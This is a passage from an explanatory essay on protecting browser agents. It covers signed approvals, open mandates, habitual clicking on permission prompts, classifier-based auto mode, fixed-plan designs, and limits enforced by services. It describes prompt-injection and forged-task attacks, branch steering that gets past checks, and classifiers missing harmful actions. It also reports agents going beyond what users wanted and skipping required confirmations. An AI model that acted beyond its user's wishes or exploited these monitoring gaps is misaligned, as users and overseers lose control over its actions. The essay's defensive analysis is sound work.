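The most practical objection is the effort. If picking up a phone, reading a record and giving a fingerprint takes 15 seconds, 40 approvals a day take ten minutes. Ji and Kong's estimate of how many users are lost at each switch between phone apps suggests that many people would not put up with this, and those who did might start approving by habit.

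Supporters reply that only a few actions need it. Opening a page or saving a draft needs no signature, but sending a signed lease, paying a bill or deleting an account is worth the 15 seconds it takes to sign. One signature can also cover several actions. The European rule allows a single code for a batch of payments if the code is specific to the total and the payees.

Batch approvals are limited by how much a person can read. A question to the European Banking Authority asked how banks could link a code to every account number in a batch file, which might list thousands. A hash solves the technical problem because it covers thousands of payees as easily as one, but it doesn't help the person who has to read the list. The European Banking Authority's *Dynamic linking for batch transactions* records a separate question about whether the payer must be made aware of every payee. Asking a user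 to approve an agent's batch of three emails to named flatmates seems reasonable, but with 300 emails the approval becomes a formality.

Another objection is that many actions can't be shown clearly on a small screen. A payment needs only a payee and an amount, but an email might run to two pages, and a change to a shared folder's permissions may be hard to explain at any length. If a language model writes a summary, the user is signing something they haven't seen, and the summary may be wrong.

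A partial solution is to build a fixed display for each common action and have the device refuse to sign anything it can't decode. The refusal would be irritating because every new type of action would need support before an agent could use it, but it would have blocked a blind signature like the one at Bybit. For long emails, the app can show the recipient and attachments first and let the user scroll through the exact text. The user may still not read it carefully, but the full text is available and the signature covers all of it.

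The hardest objection is that some tasks can't be specified exactly in advance. A user who says "arrange a time to hand over the keys" doesn't know yet which emails the agent will have to send. Often the agent can work freely until it has a finished draft, then ask the user to sign that exact email. This doesn't work when the user wants to be away while the agent negotiates.

For that case, AP2 uses an open mandate. The user signs a set of limits instead of a finished purchase, and the mandate includes the agent's public key so that no other program can use it. The agent later signs the specific purchase and presents both documents. The shop and the payment company then check that the purchase is within the limits. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish.

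An open approval for the keys might allow one email with no attachments, sent only to landlord@homes.example before 18:00. A mail service could check these limits with ordinary code, but it couldn't check that the agent agreed to a convenient time or didn't promise to leave the furniture behind. Such restrictions limit the damage, but they don't show that the user would have approved the actual message.

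Open mandates also need protection against repeated use. AP2 forbids an agent from presenting another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one, so that it can't use one authorisation to approve several purchases. An agent under an attacker's control would ignore that rule, so the shop, the payment company or the mail service has to keep a record of the authorisations it has accepted, as mail.example does with the one-time number.

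## Relying less on approval dialogs

A signed approval proves that the user agreed to one exact email, but not that they read it. If people approve nearly everything by habit, an attacker can succeed by getting a bad request in front of the user, without forging an answer. Some agents show a dialog only when a model judges an action risky, so the user may never get the chance to refuse. Defenders worried about this would put less effort into the dialog and more into limiting what an agent can do.

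### What approval rates prove

The best figures on habitual approval come from Claude Code, which is a coding agent rather than a browser agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. A later article, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people are careless, since most of the requests are probably harmless. Let *p* be the share of requests that are harmful, *c* the share of harmful requests the user catches, and *f* the share of harmless requests the user refuses anyway. The approval rate is

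*A* = (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) + *p*(1 − *c*)

When harmful requests are rare, the share of them that a user catches has almost no effect on the user's overall approval rate. Suppose one of 1,000 requests is harmful and the user refuses 30 of the other 999. The user's approval rate is 96.9% if they catch the harmful request and 97.0% if they miss it.

Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe commands, but argues that such a high approval rate suggests users are approving by reflex. It notes that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them. This contrast is some evidence of reflex, but people may reject a safe plan because they prefer a different approach.

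Browser makers' data shows the opposite pattern. According to Google's *Permissions request chip*, Chrome users on Windows allowed 6.69% of websites' requests to show notifications, blocked 9.20%, and dismissed or ignored about 83%. These figures are several years old, since they led to a redesign that gHacks' *Google is making permission prompts in Chrome less annoying* dates to February 2022.

The difference probably comes from what the user was doing at the time. A notification prompt interrupts someone with a request they rarely care about, and the page still works if they ignore it. An agent asks about a step in the user's own task, and the task stops until they answer. In both cases, people seem to choose whatever lets them continue what they were doing.

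Android Authority (2026) reports that notification prompts in Chrome 155 on Android will disappear if the user doesn't respond. An agent's approval dialog could safely do the same, as long as the software treats no response as a refusal.

### A dangerous command among ordinary ones

Anthropic also tried to measure *c* directly. Its research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

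In auto mode, a separate model called a classifier checks actions in place of the user. It blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. The testers caught six of the 116 commands the classifier allowed, so adding them as a second check would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught to only 89.6%.

The testers had no code of their own to lose, and they knew someone was evaluating them, though not for what. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been faster clickers from the start. A shell command is harder to judge than a dialog that names a stranger's email address, so the 13.6% may not apply to browser agents. Anthropic also published the result to support a change in its product. Even so, the testers missed so many of the commands that it would be unwise to assume browser users read dialogs carefully.

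The classifier makes mistakes too. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of these misses, it detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. Anthropic calls the switch to auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who check every action carefully.

The classifier relies on the user's messages to judge what the user wants, so if an injected script starts a task in the user's name, it may mistake the attacker's request for the user's. The classifier's fixed prohibitions could still block some of the worst actions, but its check on the user's intent would offer little protection.

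### When a model decides whether to ask

Chrome's fixed rules cover sensitive sites, such as banks. According to Parker, software checks each site against a list and requires confirmation before the agent opens a listed site. For messages and purchases, the agent itself has to recognise when to ask for confirmation.

Software can easily compare a web address with a list, but it is harder to tell what a click will do. Pressing Send in a webmail page is a click like any other, so something has to interpret the page to know that the click will send an email. If the agent connects directly to the mail service instead, sending is a separate function, and a fixed rule can require approval for it every time.

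OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the agent asked for confirmation 91% of the time when it should have, which the company considers an underestimate. In July 2026, OpenAI reported scores for GPT-5.6 Sol of 0.93 for general confirmations, 0.98 for financial transactions and 0.99 for high-stakes communication. If the scores measure the same thing, the model still skipped about seven in every 100 general confirmations. Several earlier models scored between 0.91 and 0.94, so the rate for general confirmations has hardly improved. The 2025 system card lists the test under the agent's own mistakes, and an attacker might make the model skip more confirmations.

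The 2025 agent also had a Watch Mode for sensitive sites such as email and banking, which paused the agent whenever the user became inactive or left the conversation. This keeps the user nearby without requiring an answer at each step, though they may not be watching.

Fixed confirmation rules can help create the habit of clicking Allow. If every email needs approval, the user sees a dialog even for a reply like "Thanks, got it". Rules that forbid an action outright don't have this problem.

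### Limits on sites, recipients and spending

The simplest approach is to limit which sites an agent can use. Anthropic lets users review and revoke the sites they have approved for Claude in Chrome. Company administrators can override those approvals by restricting the agent to a list of sites or blocking particular ones. Google makes a related argument for Chrome at work, where signed-in employees already browse under their organisation's access policies.

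Site limits matter because an agent can carry data from one site to another, as Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated. But these limits are crude, because permission to work on mail.example covers both looking up the landlord's address and sending the lease.

A read-only default is more precise. Chrome's full design separates sites where the agent may only read from sites where it may also click and type. The agent could then look up a phone number on homes.example but not submit a form there.

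An agent can leak information just by reading a page, because the web address it requests may contain private data. Parker describes a fixed check that restricts addresses written by the model to known, public ones. OpenAI similarly limited the 2025 agent's command-line tool to fetching images and certain datasets.

The service that carries out the action can enforce limits too. A mail service could let an agent send email only to listed addresses, and a bank could cap an agent's spending at $50 a day. Neither a misled model nor a script in a web page could then get past these limits. But the service has to tell the agent from the user. An agent that clicks through a signed-in webmail page has all the user's authority, so it would need its own login or a direct connection to the service.

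Another option is to make actions reversible. In auto mode, Claude Code can edit files inside a project without the classifier checking the edits, because the user can review them in version control, which records earlier versions. A mail service could hold each message for ten minutes so the user can cancel it.

Such a delay helps only if the user learns about the waiting email in time. The notice should go somewhere that page scripts can't reach, such as a phone. If the user ignores the notice, the email still goes out, so a delay is better suited to actions where a mistake would do little harm than to large payments.

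### Fixing the plan before the agent reads the page

A more ambitious approach stops web content from adding steps to the agent's task. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL, a security design for agents that work through text-based tools, to agents that look at a screen and click. Their version works like this:

1. A planning model reads the user's request, but not the screen, and writes a complete program with branches for situations the agent might meet.
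2. Ordinary software runs the program.
3. When the program needs information from the screen, a second model supplies it, such as the position of a button or whether a cookie notice is showing.
4. The program uses the answer to choose among the branches already written.

An attacker's text can mislead the second model but can't add an instruction to the program. In the lease example, the plan takes the address landlord@homes.example directly from the user's request, so a message in the inbox can't replace it.

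Because the planner can't see the screen, it has to plan for many situations that never occur. The average plan had 213 lines and about 40 branches, and roughly half of its steps were fallbacks that didn't run.

The team tested the design on OSWorld, a set of computer tasks. It completed 62 of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the protection, which gives the headline figure of 57%. But a task counted as a success if any of five plans worked. With only one plan, the design completed 31 tasks, or 28%. The lower figure is closer to what a user would experience, because nobody knows in advance which plan will work, and a failed attempt may already have changed something.

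The design also used 1.88 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as the unprotected agent. In their survey of 274 papers, Shahriar and colleagues found that stronger protection consistently takes more time and tokens.

Foerster and colleagues report an important remaining weakness they call branch steering. A page can misrepresent what is on the screen and so send the agent down a harmful branch already in the plan. They tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying structure and asking another model for a second opinion, but attacks got past both defences. Broader checks caused more false alarms on harmless tasks.

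Some tasks also can't be planned before the agent reads untrusted text. If the user says "do whatever the landlord's last email asks", the necessary steps are in that email. The design assumes the request is genuine, so a script that forges the request also determines the plan. A fixed plan also doesn't stop a script in mail.example from changing the draft after the agent has filled it in.

Approvals benefit because the user can inspect the plan before anything happens. The 39% rejection rate in Claude Code suggests that people engage more with plans than with single commands. Few users will read 213 lines of branching code, though, so the software would have to extract the important parts, such as the sites, files and recipients the plan can use.

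### The case for keeping the dialog

Even a weak approval dialog may be the last barrier to an attack. TechRadar reported that the forged click disclosed in July had a higher severity score with approvals off, because it then required no action from the user. The user could still refuse when approvals were on.

The dialog may also work better against a forged task than the 13.6% suggests. Anthropic's testers met the dangerous command in the middle of their own work, whereas a forged task makes a dialog appear when the user hasn't asked for anything, which is much more suspicious. Nobody seems to have measured how often people would notice that something is wrong.

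When Anthropic's Chrome extension was new, Willison (2025) argued against letting agents act alone. In Anthropic's tests of the extension's autonomous mode, 23.6% of prompt injection attacks succeeded, and added safeguards reduced this to 11.2%. He called the lower figure "still a catastrophic failure rate".

Models have become much harder to mislead since then. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs in July 2026, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Even with approvals bypassed and no additional safeguards, the average success rate was 0.09%. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a similar automatic reviewer, 5.83% of attempts succeeded. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to indirect prompt injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79% in internal tests.

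These results weaken Willison's argument, but they only measure whether hostile content can mislead the model, and a script can start a task or answer a dialog without misleading it. Trajectory Labs also used its own browser tools, not the companies' browser extensions.

Supporters of auto mode can fairly reply that many users have already given up on careful review. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with approvals bypassed, and an automatic check is a clear improvement for those users. When Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged, it found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. However, users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

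Auto mode is probably a step backward for someone who sends ten emails a week through an agent and reads each one. Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes. The mode that skips all approvals is much harder to justify in a browser with signed-in accounts, because it removes both the user's check and the classifier's.

### The lease email under fixed limits

Suppose the agent has its own connection to mail.example, which enforces these limits:

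- The agent can write only to landlord@homes.example and two flatmates.
- It can attach files only from a folder named Lease.
- It can send at most five emails a day.
- Each email waits ten minutes while the user's phone shows the recipient and the attachment, with a button to cancel.

The user asks the agent to send lease.pdf to the landlord, and the email goes out ten minutes later without an approval dialog.

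| What goes wrong | What happens |
|---|---|
| A web page persuades the agent to send the lease to a stranger | mail.example refuses |
| A script forges a request to send the lease to a stranger | mail.example refuses |
| The agent attaches an unsigned copy from the same folder | The email goes out unless the user cancels it |
| The agent promises the landlord that the user will pay for repairs | The email goes out unless the user cancels it, and the notice doesn't show the promise |
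| The landlord has changed address | mail.example refuses until the user updates the list |
| A script in the webmail page sends an email as the user | The limits don't apply, because they cover only the agent's connection |

An approval dialog handles the first two failures worst, since a script might answer it or a hurried user might click Allow. The limits stop both failures without requiring anyone's attention. They do much less to prevent the promise to pay for repairs, because no fixed rule can determine whether the user would have agreed to it.

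The limits also move the risk to the list of recipients. Anyone who can add an address can send the lease there, so changing the list should require the strongest approval available, such as one signed on the phone.

A person still needs to decide when an action can do lasting harm and software can't tell whether the user wants it. For a browser agent, that includes:

- sending private information to somebody new
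- making a promise or accepting terms in the user's name
- paying a new recipient, or more than the agreed limit
- permanently deleting something that has no copy
- giving another person or program access to an account
- loosening the agent's own limits.

If limits handle the routine steps, a user might see two dialogs a day instead of 40. The user may still not read them carefully, since Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. The remaining dialogs should at least look different from routine ones and show the unusual detail, such as a new recipient, first.
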